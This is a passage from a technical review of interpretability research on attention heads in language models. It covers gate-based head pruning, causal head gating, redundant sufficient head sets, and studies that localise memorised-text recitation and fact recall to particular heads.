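Researchers can give every head a gate and train all the gates together instead of testing groups of heads one by one. In the earlier toy model, either head B or head D is enough. When both gates are at 1, turning one down slightly does not raise the task loss, so a small penalty for open gates starts to close both. As they close, the model depends more on what remains of the two heads, and closing them further starts to raise the task loss. Training can then settle with one head on and the other off, and chance may determine which one stays on.

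### Pruning a translation model with gates

In 2019, Voita and colleagues used gates to find out how few heads a translation model needs. The obvious penalty is the number of gates that aren't zero, but that number changes in whole steps, so gradient descent can't use it. They instead made each gate a random draw, with some probability of being exactly 0 and some of being exactly 1, and trained the probabilities:

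loss = translation loss + λ × Σᵢ P(gate i is not 0)

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and a larger λ closes more of them. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, so the result was an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

The encoder had 48 heads. On a standard English-to-Russian dataset, removing 38 of them lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25.

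Voita and colleagues had already sorted the heads by what they attend to. Some nearly always attend to the next or previous word. Others pick out a grammatical relation, such as a verb's subject, more accurately than a guess based on position. One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence. The gates switched off these specialised heads last, and an encoder pruned to 17 heads still had all of these functions.

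However, the encoder's weights kept training along with the gates. As the gates removed heads, a few of the remaining heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. The experiment therefore shows that ten heads are enough for an encoder that can adapt as heads are removed, but not that the original encoder relied on only ten.

### How causal head gating works

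Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoid this problem by freezing the model's weights and training only the gates. Each head's gate has the same value for every prompt, and fitting all the gates takes minutes even in models with billions of parameters. Unlike activation patching, the method needs no matched pairs of prompts. It can use any text with a correct continuation, including a worked solution to a mathematics problem.

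For a set of gates G, the loss is

loss(G) = −Σ log P(answer | prompt, G) − λ Σ ln(g / (1 − g))

The first sum is the ordinary log loss over the dataset. The second is over the heads, where g is each head's gate. The quantity ln(g / (1 − g)) is 0 for a half-open gate (g = 0.5), about 2.2 for g = 0.9 and about −2.2 for g = 0.1. Nam and colleagues clip it so that the log loss keeps more influence than the second sum, which rewards open gates when λ is positive and closed gates when λ is negative.

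One fit wouldn't be enough to interpret a gate. A gate near 1 could mean that the task needs the head, or just that nothing pushed the gate anywhere else. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates in three steps:

1. Train them with λ = 0, so that only the task matters.
2. Starting from those values, train them again with a positive λ. Call the results G⁺.
3. Return to the values from step 1 and train with a negative λ. Call the results G⁻.

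A head that helps should stay on in both G⁺ and G⁻, and a head that does harm should stay off in both. If a head makes no difference, its gate goes whichever way λ pushes it. Each head gets three scores:

- Facilitation = G⁻
- Interference = 1 − G⁺
- Irrelevance = G⁺ × (1 − G⁻)

| Invented head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
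| Y | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Z | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Head X is facilitating, Y is interfering and Z is irrelevant. (At one point the paper swaps G⁺ and G⁻ in the irrelevance formula. That would give Z a score of 0.001, so it is presumably a misprint.)

These labels depend on the other gates. If either head B or head D alone is enough, the positive λ leaves both on, while the negative λ may turn off D and keep B. B then counts as facilitating and D as irrelevant, although the two are interchangeable and another fit could reverse the labels. A high facilitation score means that the model needs the head when the other heads this fit switched off are missing, but the intact model may not need it at all.

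Nam and colleagues checked the scores by switching heads on and off, in order of score, with the other gates at their G⁺ values. Turning off facilitating heads made the right answer less probable, turning off interfering heads made it more probable, and irrelevant heads had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the labels are right in the setting that produced them, which is the only setting the method is meant to cover.

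### Ten fits to the same task

Nam and colleagues fitted gates to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, ten times for each task. They count a head as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant if its score for that category is at least 0.5. The first two columns of figures below are averages, and the last two give the range across the four models.

| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant | Facilitating in at least one fit | Facilitating in all ten |
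|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 68–73% | 0.7–1.5% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 57–75% | 3.0–18.7% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 74–81% | 18.3–38.3% |

Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit. But in Llama-3.1-8B, only about 14 of the 1,024 heads facilitated syntax in every fit.

The syntax results fall between perfect agreement across fits and random selection, but closer to random selection. If every fit had found the same heads, 25.6% would have been facilitating in at least one fit and the same 25.6% in all ten. If each fit had independently picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 95% would have been facilitating at least once and practically none in all ten. The mathematics results are much more stable, since random picks would have left only about 0.2% of heads facilitating in all ten fits. Mathematics may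 also need more heads because the dataset requires several skills, including understanding English, reasoning in steps and writing formulas.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task and overlap little. A set counts as sufficient if it works with all the feed-forward blocks in place, since those have no gates. The conclusion also holds only if the fits differ because of the model rather than because of noise in training the gates. The choice of method can greatly affect which components are found. Li and Subramani used two methods to find the important components for the same task, and the resulting sets had an average overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in the two sets combined). With one of those methods, the sets for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

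Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they tested each set of connections on its own. They trained on-off gates for about 32,500 connections in GPT-2, then repeated the training with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier sets. Two of the sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each scored 100% on the indirect-object task with every other connection set to zero. The two sets shared only 96 connections, though that is roughly double the 46 or so expected by chance.

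Over 20 runs with the penalty, average accuracy was 99.6%, and just 11 connections appeared in every set. Those 11 alone gave an accuracy of over 90%. Each set had a thousand or so connections, and random sets of that size would almost certainly have none common to all 20. These results may mean that the task has a very small core and that most of the connections in each set could be different without much effect. Chen and colleagues instead treat the small overlap as evidence against a common core.

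### What the similarity between models means

Nam and colleagues also compared scores between models. Six pairs of models, three tasks and three scores gave 54 correlations, with an average of 0.992 and a minimum of 0.949. They report the correlations as a measure of how similar the distributions of scores are, so the high values don't show that the same heads do the same jobs in every model.

Correlating sorted scores and correlating scores position by position can give very different results. Suppose four heads in one model have facilitation scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.8, and the heads in the same positions in another model have 0.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The two lists are identical when sorted from lowest to highest, so their correlation is 1, but it is about −0.98 when the scores are compared position by position.

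Heads can't be matched by position across most of these models, which have 512, 672 or 1,024 heads, and the paper describes no other way of pairing them. The 3-billion-parameter model and its instruction-tuned version have the same layout, so comparing their individual heads would be meaningful. A near-perfect match would be surprising, though, because the heads for syntax vary so much between fits to a single model.

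The correlations therefore support the claim that the models use a similar share of their heads for a task in a typical fit. They don't measure how consistently the same heads are facilitating from one fit to the next. For common sense, 18.7% of heads in the largest model were facilitating in all ten fits, compared with at most 4.5% in the other models.

### Separating instructions from examples

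Many tasks combine several abilities, and ordinary gates can't tell them apart. A model that sees ten pairs of opposites and then a new word has to work out what the task is and also produce the opposite. Nam and colleagues separate the two by presenting the same task in another way, with an instruction and a single example. They then train one set of gates to keep performance on one format and destroy it on the other:

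contrastive loss = loss on the format to keep − loss on the format to forget

They tried this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with six simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a word's plural. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth, so the gates couldn't succeed just by disabling heads for one kind of answer. These are the results when plurals were the held-out task:

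| Gates trained to | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep examples, forget instructions | 98% → 92% | 98% → 0% |
| Keep instructions, forget examples | 98% → 0% | 98% → 21% |

The gates that make the model forget instructions are highly selective here, but those that make it forget examples also ruin most of its ability to follow the instruction. Of the six tasks, the model could still do four from examples after forgetting instructions, and three from instructions after forgetting examples. Nam and colleagues conclude that the two abilities may be separable at the level of heads, but that heads for understanding a task can also help to carry it out.

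The transfer to a sixth task is the most impressive result, because it suggests that the gates affect a general way of working out what to do. The drop to 0% is harder to interpret, because subtracting a loss trains the gates to make the right answer as improbable as possible. They may have kept heads that push the model towards wrong answers, so the drop doesn't show that they removed everything the model needs for that format. The same caution applies when researchers train gates to make a model recite less of its training text.

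In the formula as written, both losses include the same λ term, which cancels out, so λ should have no effect. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check how the code handles this term.

### A search for minimal sufficient sets

In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) look for the smallest set of heads with a particular kind of redundancy. After the whole set is removed, putting back any K of its heads must restore performance to a threshold. When K = 10, any set of ten heads meets this condition, because putting all ten back gives the intact model. The definition therefore relies on another property they list, that the model performs poorly without the set.

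Their method is a random search rather than learned gates:

1. Remove the heads in five neighbouring layers at a time, and keep the quarter of layers where this does the most damage. The heads in those layers are the candidates.
2. Switch off all the candidates, then switch a random half of them back on. Do this ten times with different halves.
3. If the worst half falls short of the threshold, discard those heads. Otherwise, try subsets half as large.
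4. Stop when the subsets are down to ten heads and even the worst one reaches the threshold.

The threshold depends on a number ε between 0 and 1:

threshold = score without the candidates + ε × (full score − score without the candidates)

Chowdhary and colleagues tested Gemma-9B on telling right from wrong examples of grammar ("that actress" against "that actresses"), sums and word problems, with ε set to 0.25. For grammar, the full score was 0.86 and the score without the candidate heads was 0.50, giving a threshold of 0.59. Guessing would score 0.50, so a set of heads can count as sufficient while restoring very little. Because the score is the accuracy of a simple classifier that reads the model's last layer, the study tests only whether the heads make the distinction readable from that layer.

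Over 20 trials, the heads used for grammar were mostly in the first seven layers, while those used for checking sums were spread throughout the network. For each task, a few heads appeared in almost every trial, and these mostly differed between the two tasks. The other heads varied from trial to trial, which Chowdhary and colleagues suggest is a sign of several equivalent circuits. This variation could also come from the search, because step 3 can discard half the candidates based on ten random draws. Two trials could easily end with different heads even if the model had only one good set.

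### How a few heads can be necessary when many sets are sufficient

The evidence for many sufficient sets is compatible with results in which removing a handful of heads ruins an ability. In an invented example, a task needs head A and ten further steps, each of which either of two heads can do. Removing A ruins the task, but there are still 2¹⁰, or 1,024, smallest sufficient sets, each made up of A and one head from every pair, or 11 of the 21 heads.

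Fitting gates ten times would probably find ten different sets of facilitating heads. Head A would be in every set, and nearly all the other heads would be in at least one. That is roughly the pattern for syntax in the Llama models. Removing A would make the model fail the task, and so would removing both heads in any pair, but removing only one head from a pair would have no effect.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) formalize this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* using *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal leaves no sufficient set. In the invented task, A is a blocking set by itself, and so is each pair. Every sufficient set must contain at least one member of every blocking set, because otherwise it would survive that blocking set's removal. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set with a member from every blocking set is also the smallest sufficient set, if adding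 components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

The five mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B are close to being a blocking set, since removing them cut the model's score by about half. If the theorem's assumption held, most ways of solving the problems would involve at least one of the five, though not necessarily all of them. The five might not be enough to solve the problems by themselves. Nam and colleagues found that about 260 heads in the same model facilitated mathematics in all ten fits, though on a different dataset. Checking whether the five are among them would be a simple way to connect the two results.

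The assumption is strong, because real models contain components that do harm. Any interfering head breaks it if switching that head on can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The three connections that Chen and colleagues identified give another example. Without them, the full model scored 31% on the indirect-object task, so it must do badly on at least one of the task's two versions, which differ in the order of the names. Yet for each version, Chen and colleagues found a small set that worked well without any of the three. On at least one version, then, a small set works while a larger set that contains it fails.

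Harmful components can also make a head look necessary even when it contributes nothing. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which one component produces the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing either of the two breaks the result, because nothing then cancels the other. All three components therefore seem necessary when removed one at a time, but the first is sufficient on its own.

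The number of sufficient sets also depends on the test. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used activation patching on the indirect-object task. They replaced a few heads' outputs with those from a prompt with a different answer, and called the set of heads sufficient if the model switched to that answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads. In each of five models with the same design but different random seeds, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient.

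Patching probably finds fewer sufficient sets than gates do because the unpatched heads still carry information about the original prompt, which the patched heads have to outweigh. When gates switch the other heads off, even a weak backup head may be enough. Under either test, the sufficient sets can differ between training runs of the same model. He and colleagues compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m, which all reached 91% to 99% accuracy on the task. One head was sufficient in two of the runs, while the smallest sufficient set they found in another had five heads.

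It is much easier to show that a set of heads is sufficient than to show that no smaller set would be, because the first requires only one working set. In models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues needed between 32 and about 45,000 patched runs to find one. They needed 100,000 to 300,000 patched runs to rule out every pair of heads in a model.

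## Whether memorised text depends on particular heads

Researchers can use gates to find which heads a task needs, and to test what a model loses when they remove the heads that ordinary language does not need. The model might lose the ability to recite memorised text verbatim. If reciting training passages and predicting ordinary text relied on different heads, a developer could stop a model from reproducing private or copyrighted text without making it worse at anything else. DPC can't show whether this is the case, because it concerns what a model learned about one task rather than whether it can recite particular passages.

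### Removing the heads that WikiText doesn't need

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, tested GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models. They count a passage as memorised if the model, given the first k tokens and always picking the most probable next token, produces the following k tokens exactly. They used 16, 32 and 50 for k. For GPT-2-XL, they searched a large collection of web pages and found between 4,800 and 5,590 such passages, depending on k. For each Pythia model, they took 20,000 passages from a public list.

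Their method for choosing heads never uses the memorised passages. It freezes the model's weights, gives each head an on-off gate, and trains the gates on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The loss is

loss = max(0, gated log loss − original log loss − ln r) + λ × Σᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is a soft version of head i's gate, between 0 and 1. The head is on if sᵢ is above 0.5 and off otherwise. The model runs with the on-off values, but the gradient passes through the soft ones.

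The first term caps perplexity, and r is the largest permitted ratio of the new perplexity to the old. An r of 1.05 would let the log loss rise by ln 1.05, or 0.049, without a penalty. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro set r to 1, so any rise is penalised. They set λ to 0.0001, so closing a gate lowers the objective by at most about 0.0001. Once the model is at the cap, closing a head is worthwhile only if it adds less than that to the log loss. If the gated model predicts the text better than the original, more heads can be closed without a penalty until perplexity reaches the cap.

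The formula doesn't reward the gated model for beating the original. However, the researchers kept the gates from whichever of the 1,000 training steps had the lowest gated loss relative to the original loss, measured on a batch of eight passages. That choice may explain why perplexity fell instead of just staying level. They measured the final perplexity on a separate part of WikiText:

| Model | Heads removed | WikiText perplexity | Passages recited (k = 32) |
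|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | None of 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| | 729 chosen by gates | 9.16 | 473 |
| | 729 at random | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | None of 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| | 396 chosen by gates | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| | 396 at random | 18.30 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | None of 1,024 | 6.90 | 20,000 |
| | 374 chosen by gates | 6.73 | 3,500 |
| | 374 at random | 17.20 | 4,751 |

The random figures are averages over five draws. In GPT-2-XL, random removal stopped slightly more recitation than the gates did, but it left the model with a perplexity of 147. At that level the model has lost most of its ability to predict English, and it recites less because it can barely write a sentence. A count of recited passages therefore means little without a measure of how well the model still handles other text.

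The result is impressive given that control. The gates removed 61% of GPT-2-XL's heads and cut its recitation of memorised text by 91%, and the model got better at predicting Wikipedia articles.

### How much the language control covers

WikiText is a narrow control, though. The gates were trained on Wikipedia articles, while GPT-2-XL's memorised passages came from all kinds of web pages. A model that improves on WikiText after losing most of its heads has probably become more specialised in Wikipedia-like text. It may have become worse at predicting web pages in general, and it would then reproduce fewer memorised passages even if the missing heads had nothing to do with memorisation.

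Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro scored each pruned model only on the benchmark used to choose its heads. They acknowledge that their benchmarks may miss other abilities, such as recalling facts and reasoning over long texts. A better control would be perplexity on unmemorised passages from the same web pages. They collected such passages but report only the model's confidence on them, measured as the gap between the logits of its two most probable tokens. In GPT-2-XL, this gap fell from 2.02 to 1.76 on unmemorised passages and from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised ones. The small drop on unmemorised passages is somewhat reassuring, but a model can stay about as confident while making more mistakes.

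The count also overstates how much memorised text the model has lost, because small errors add up, as they do in An and colleagues' whole-target scores. If errors were independent, 92.6% accuracy per token would leave 8.5% of passages intact, the same share that survived in GPT-2-XL. The pruned model could therefore still retain most of each passage.

Any disturbance would lower the count somewhat, because the set contains only passages that the original models recited. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, drew passages from the same public list for Pythia and couldn't reproduce 10–20% of them even with the models intact. They attribute this to small numerical differences in hardware and software.

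Longer prompts may also restore some of the memorised text. The pruned GPT-2-XL reproduced 6% of its passages when k was 16, 9% when k was 32 and 23% when k was 50, even though the test at k = 50 requires the longest continuation. The sets of passages differ, so the prompt may not be the only reason. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that longer prompts, random sampling or deliberate attacks could still extract training data, and that a lower count does not guarantee privacy.

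### Is memorisation spread over many heads?

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also trained gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This selected different, smaller sets of heads, and removing them also reduced recitation. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the 249 selected heads cut the recitation count from 20,000 to 6,995 and left accuracy on LAMBADA at about 75%. Removing 249 random heads cut the count to 7,326 but reduced accuracy to 36%. In GPT-2-XL, removing the 558 selected heads cut the count from 5,540 to 1,133. That result has no reliable random comparison, because the paper lists the same random counts for 558 heads as for 729.

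The paper concludes that memorisation is spread across the attention heads, because removing different sets of heads suppresses it. But a few heads that belong to more than one set could account for much of the effect. The two sets for GPT-2-XL contain 729 and 558 of the model's 1,200 heads, so they must share at least 87, and two random sets of those sizes would share about 339. The paper doesn't report how many they share.

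The random removals in Pythia are better evidence. Removing 39% of the heads in Pythia-2.8B at random cut recitation by 78% on average. If recitation depended on one head, a random draw would remove that head 39% of the time, so recitation should fall by only about 39% on average. Recitation evidently depends on many heads. It may depend on them for the same reason that ordinary prediction does, though, since the random removals also more than doubled perplexity.

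According to the paper, when the model recites memorised text, its heads concentrate their attention on the same few positions and together push it towards the memorised token. In the intact GPT-2-XL, cases where a head put over 95% of its attention on one position were 1.76 times as common in memorised passages as in others. After pruning, the ratio was 1.32. Agreement between heads also fell, as did the model's confidence.

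These measurements show that several things changed together, but not that sharper attention causes recitation. Pruning could have reduced both the sharpness and the confidence by disrupting the inputs to later layers. Memorised passages are also unusually predictable, and heads might attend just as sharply to predictable text that the model has never seen. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe the evidence as correlational and leave a comparison with equally predictable text to future work. A direct test would flatten the heads' attention without removing the heads, then check whether recitation stops.

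### Single heads in small models

Other researchers have found individual heads that seem closely tied to recitation. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, which has 144 heads. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 100-token paragraphs, then compared 442 paragraphs that it completed exactly with 12,422 for which it got at most the first ten tokens of the continuation right.

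Stoehr and colleagues looked for weights they could change to make the memorised paragraphs less probable without affecting the model's predictions for the others. The gradients for this objective were largest in the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1. That head attends mainly to the rarest words in the prompt. Replacing one distinctive word, "email", with a random token shortened the exact continuation of one paragraph by 45 tokens, even though the word was about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt. They suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking it up.

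This account of what the head does is plausible, but the researchers identified the head from gradients and attention patterns rather than by removing it. Their activation patching pointed to other components. To test their localisation, they fine-tuned the 0.1% of the model's weights with the largest gradients, not this head alone. This removed more of the memorised text and did less harm to other continuations than fine-tuning every weight. Fine-tuning a random 0.1% had little success. The result supports the claim that a small share of weights matters a lot, but the paper concludes that memorisation is spread over several layers.

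Eichin and colleagues removed single heads from the three attention layers where memorised passages had pushed the weights in the most similar directions during training. In Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, setting the weights of head 0 in layer 0 to zero left the models able to recite only six of 64 memorised passages. Most of the other heads had little effect when removed.

Log loss on passages that the model had not memorised rose by about 0.25, which multiplies perplexity by 1.28. That is much less damage than removing head (0, 10) does to GPT-2, but it isn't negligible. A head in the first layer feeds every later layer, so removing it could damage something basic, and that damage would show up first in a test that requires 32 correct tokens in a row. Removing other heads that raise ordinary log loss by the same amount would show whether this one has a special role in recitation.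 The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

Eichin and colleagues got a more selective effect by removing individual weights. They estimated how much each weight had helped the model learn the memorised passages, then set the highest-scoring ones to zero. In Pythia-1B, removing about 0.002% of the weights outside the embeddings stopped recitation and raised the loss on other passages by less than 0.1. Most of these weights were in attention layers. The researchers chose the weights using the same 64 passages they tested on, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing them would stop the model from reciting anything else.

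### Early layers and late layers

The heads that Stoehr and Eichin found are near the start of the network, but Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, conclude that memorisation comes mainly from attention near the end. They tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. They made each token in a layer attend only to itself, rather than zeroing the layer's attention, so the token's own value vector replaced the usual weighted sum of value vectors. The layer still adds the usual kind of output to the residual stream, but its heads can't bring in information from other tokens. This should do less general damage than zeroing.

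Bypassing an early layer ended recitation but also reduced scores on general benchmarks, sometimes to the level of guessing. Bypassing a layer in the last quarter of the network often reduced recitation a lot while benchmark scores hardly changed. The effect was smaller in larger models, so Menta and colleagues also bypassed a whole quarter of the layers at once. Exact recitation then fell almost to zero whichever quarter they chose. The only difference was that bypassing the last quarter did the least harm to other abilities.

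Late attention is therefore the best place to intervene, but this doesn't mean the model stores the passages there. Recitation depends on attention throughout the network, although the model can lose much of the attention in the last quarter and still do well on the benchmarks. Some of this difference comes from the tests. Several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model can give the correct answer a considerably lower probability and still rank it first, whereas a recitation fails at the first wrong token.

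In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier offer another explanation for the conflict between early and late layers. They suggest that the studies mixed two kinds of memorised text. A model can often *guess* a continuation that repeats its prompt or follows a template, such as a list of numbered files, but it has to *recall* other passages. Dentan and colleagues count a passage as guessed if it continues a repeating or counting pattern, or if its two halves overlap heavily.

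Dentan and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks to sort passages into guessed, recalled and not memorised, using only maps of Pythia's attention. The networks were right about 90% of the time, so attention patterns do differ between the three groups. Attention in the lower layers was most useful for identifying guessed passages, and attention in the last layers for recalled ones. They also found that 54% of the passages in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were computer code, which follows strict patterns. That could explain why an early head stood out in that dataset.

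Dentan and colleagues' explanation probably doesn't cover everything. Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and passages with repeated sections, yet still found the lower layers most involved in memorisation. Model size may partly explain the difference, since Dentan and colleagues studied only models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and in Eichin and colleagues' larger models the attention layers shared by memorised passages were higher up. Dentan and colleagues' evidence is also indirect, because it shows which attention patterns help a classifier rather than which ones the model needs. Bypassing early and late layers separately for guessed and recalled passages would test their explanation.

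### Memorised passages that the model partly predicts

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that recitation is inseparable from general language ability, because even a passage the model has to recall contains many words it could have predicted anyway. They continued training Pythia models from saved checkpoints, with and without new passages inserted into the data, so they knew exactly what each model had seen and how often.

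They tested what a recited token depends on by replacing the residual stream at one position in the prompt with the residual stream from a random text. If the model had stored the passage as a unit and used the prompt to retrieve it, the replacement should have been able to disrupt every token that followed. Only some tokens changed, and the share that depended on the prompt fell as the recitation went on. The model apparently produced the rest by ordinary prediction from the words it had just written.

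Models also seem to use their general ability to predict text when they memorise a passage. Later checkpoints, which predict text better in general, memorised longer stretches of the new passages. Passages with shuffled tokens were usually harder to memorise than the originals. If the model just attached each passage to a unique label, the order of the tokens shouldn't matter much.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied how recitation starts and how it continues separately. They shortened the prompts for memorised Wikipedia passages until the next token would decide whether GPT-Neo 125M recited the passage or wrote something else. They then used a fast approximation of activation patching to find which connections mattered at that point and which mattered after the model received the next memorised token.

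Each set contained at most 5% of the model's connections. The connections that could start a recitation could also continue it, but the set found for continuing it wasn't enough to start one. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding, because continuing a passage may require little more than ordinary prediction. Lasy and colleagues also found that the connections for preventing recitation worked on code, emails and general web pages, while those for causing it were more specific to one kind of text. A general way of interrupting recitation seems easier to find than a general store of passages.

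Huang and colleagues expect that removing memorised text without making the model worse will be very difficult. This seems to conflict with the results from GPT-2-XL, largely because the two studies define removal differently. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro counted a passage as removed once the model got one token wrong. Huang and colleagues tested erasure methods by trying to extract the passage in other ways, and found that the methods often left the information in place and also damaged the model. Nobody has applied those tests to the pruned GPT-2-XL.

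### When memorised answers survive better than reasoning

Removing attention can hurt other abilities more than it hurts memorisation. This often happened in Du and colleagues' small transformers, which had memorised wrong answers to addition and two-fact questions. The researchers found important heads and, following Menta and colleagues, forced each token to attend only to itself in those heads.

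For the two-fact questions, four heads matched the steps of the reasoning. Given "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", one head attended to "Adam", two to "mentor" and one to "crush". Disabling any of these steps greatly reduced the model's preference for the right answer to new questions, but had a milder effect on the wrong answers it had memorised. Du and colleagues infer that a memorised answer depends on many cues, so the model can lose one and still use the others. Reasoning needs every step, because the model cannot look up the mentor's crush without the mentor's name.

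On addition problems, disabling the heads that read the first digit of each number hurt correct addition more than memorised answers, while disabling the heads that read the second digit hurt memorised answers more. This also suggests that memorised answers draw on several parts of the input, since the second digits contribute little to the first digit of a sum.

The contrast with GPT-2-XL depends partly on the length of the memorised item. Du and colleagues measured support for only the first token of the answer. Damage that lowers the score by 7.4% on a one-token test lowers it by over 91% on a 32-token test, so studies can differ on how robust memorisation looks even if the damage to each token is the same. The content also differs, because a wrong sum conflicts with a rule the model has learned, whereas a recited passage mostly follows the rules of English.

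### Memory heads and context heads

Recalling a fact is a separate ability from reciting a passage. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied what happens when a fact learned in training conflicts with the prompt. Their prompts stated, for example, that the capital of France was Rome, then asked for the capital of France. A model answers "Paris" if it relies on its training and "Rome" if it relies on the prompt. They used only countries whose capitals the model could already recall.

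They found *memory heads*, which favour the answer from training, and *context heads*, which favour the answer in the prompt. Both kinds are mostly in the middle and later layers. To score a context head, they used a form of activation patching that isolates one head at a time:

1. Run the model on the prompt with "Rome" and save every head's output.
2. Replace "Rome" with a placeholder, run the model again and save the outputs.
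3. Run the first prompt again with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except for one head, which gets its output from step 2.
4. Measure how much the logit of "Rome" changes.

A similar procedure scores memory heads. Jin and colleagues then set the heads that favoured the unwanted answer to zero. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Heads removed | Answer from training | Answer from prompt | Neither |
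|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 40.8% | 0.0% |
| Context heads | 97.9% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Memory heads | 27.5% | 68.9% | 3.6% |

The last column is a basic control, because a badly damaged model would often give neither answer. When the researchers used simple gradient scores to choose which heads to remove so that the model would give the answer from training, 17.8% of answers were neither. The heads they found by patching are much more selective on this task.

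Removing those heads also affected other kinds of fact, with more side effects. Without the context heads chosen using facts about capital cities, GPT-2 XL gave the answer from training to 74.4% of questions about official languages, up from 42.2%, but the share of answers that matched neither training nor the context rose from zero to 15.8%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may have other functions and that they did not test how pruning affects the model's general abilities.

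The evidence fits a "memory head" that fetches the fact, although the name suggests that the head stores it. When Jin and colleagues switched off parts of GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward networks mattered most in the early layers, and attention mattered most in later layers, at the position where the model answers. They suggest that the early feed-forward networks add information about France to the vector for "France", and that the later heads carry "Paris" from there to the end of the prompt. As with Llama's mathematics heads, removing memory heads can't show whether they store the fact or fetch it.

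It is still unclear whether these heads contribute to recitation. Context heads copy from the prompt, so they might help with the passages that Dentan and colleagues call "guessed", while memory heads might help with "recalled" ones. Removing each group of heads and counting how many passages of each kind the model still recites would test this. Asking the pruned GPT-2-XL for capital cities would test whether the heads it needs for reciting web pages are also the ones it needs for facts.

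## Heads that represent a concept and heads that drive the answer

Removing a head measures what the model loses without it, but does not show what the head was adding to the residual stream. Some researchers instead start by scoring heads by the vectors they add, then check whether those heads affect the model's answers. The two methods often identify different heads.

### Ranking heads by the direction of their output

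Su and colleagues first turn a concept into a vector. One way is to average the residual stream over inputs that share the concept and, if there are contrasting inputs, subtract their average. Another is to take a direction from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rebuild each of a model's internal vectors from a few directions in a large set. Some of these directions respond to recognisable things, such as dogs or French.

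They then compare each head's output with the concept vector:

score(h) = average over inputs p of cos(a(h, p), v)

Here a(h, p) is what head h adds to the stream on input p, and v is the concept vector. The cosine is 0 when these two vectors are at right angles. Scoring every head takes one ordinary run per input. Su and colleagues keep the three to ten heads that stand out and multiply their outputs by a shared number. Multiplying by −1 flips the sign of the outputs, which changes the stream in the same direction as zero ablation but by twice as much.

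In Gemma-2-2B-IT, the five of the 208 heads that scored highest for French were all in layer 16 or later, out of 26. Given 3,188 questions in French, the model replied in French 85.35% of the time. Flipping the five heads' signs cut that to 1.66%. Steering the model with the autoencoder's French direction reduced it only to 3.98%, even after a search for the best strength.

The five heads clearly influence which language the model replies in, but this doesn't show that they store French. A head that only signals "answer in French" would pass this test even if other components held all the vocabulary and grammar. The test measures the language of the replies, not whether they answer the question. Su and colleagues also don't report what happens when they flip five other heads from the same layers. Flipping is a stronger edit than removal because it pushes the model away from French.

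Edits to other concepts were less precise. With the "San Francisco" heads flipped, the model listed New York City and London among five cities in California, so the edit damaged more than its knowledge of one city. Su and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder's direction mixes several related concepts. They also strengthened five "reasoning" heads, which raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on school mathematics problems from 84.61% to 85.44%. That gain is about 11 of the test's 1,319 problems, too few to rule out chance, especially since the researchers had tried several multipliers. Gemma-7B gained more, from 54.36% to 56.71%.

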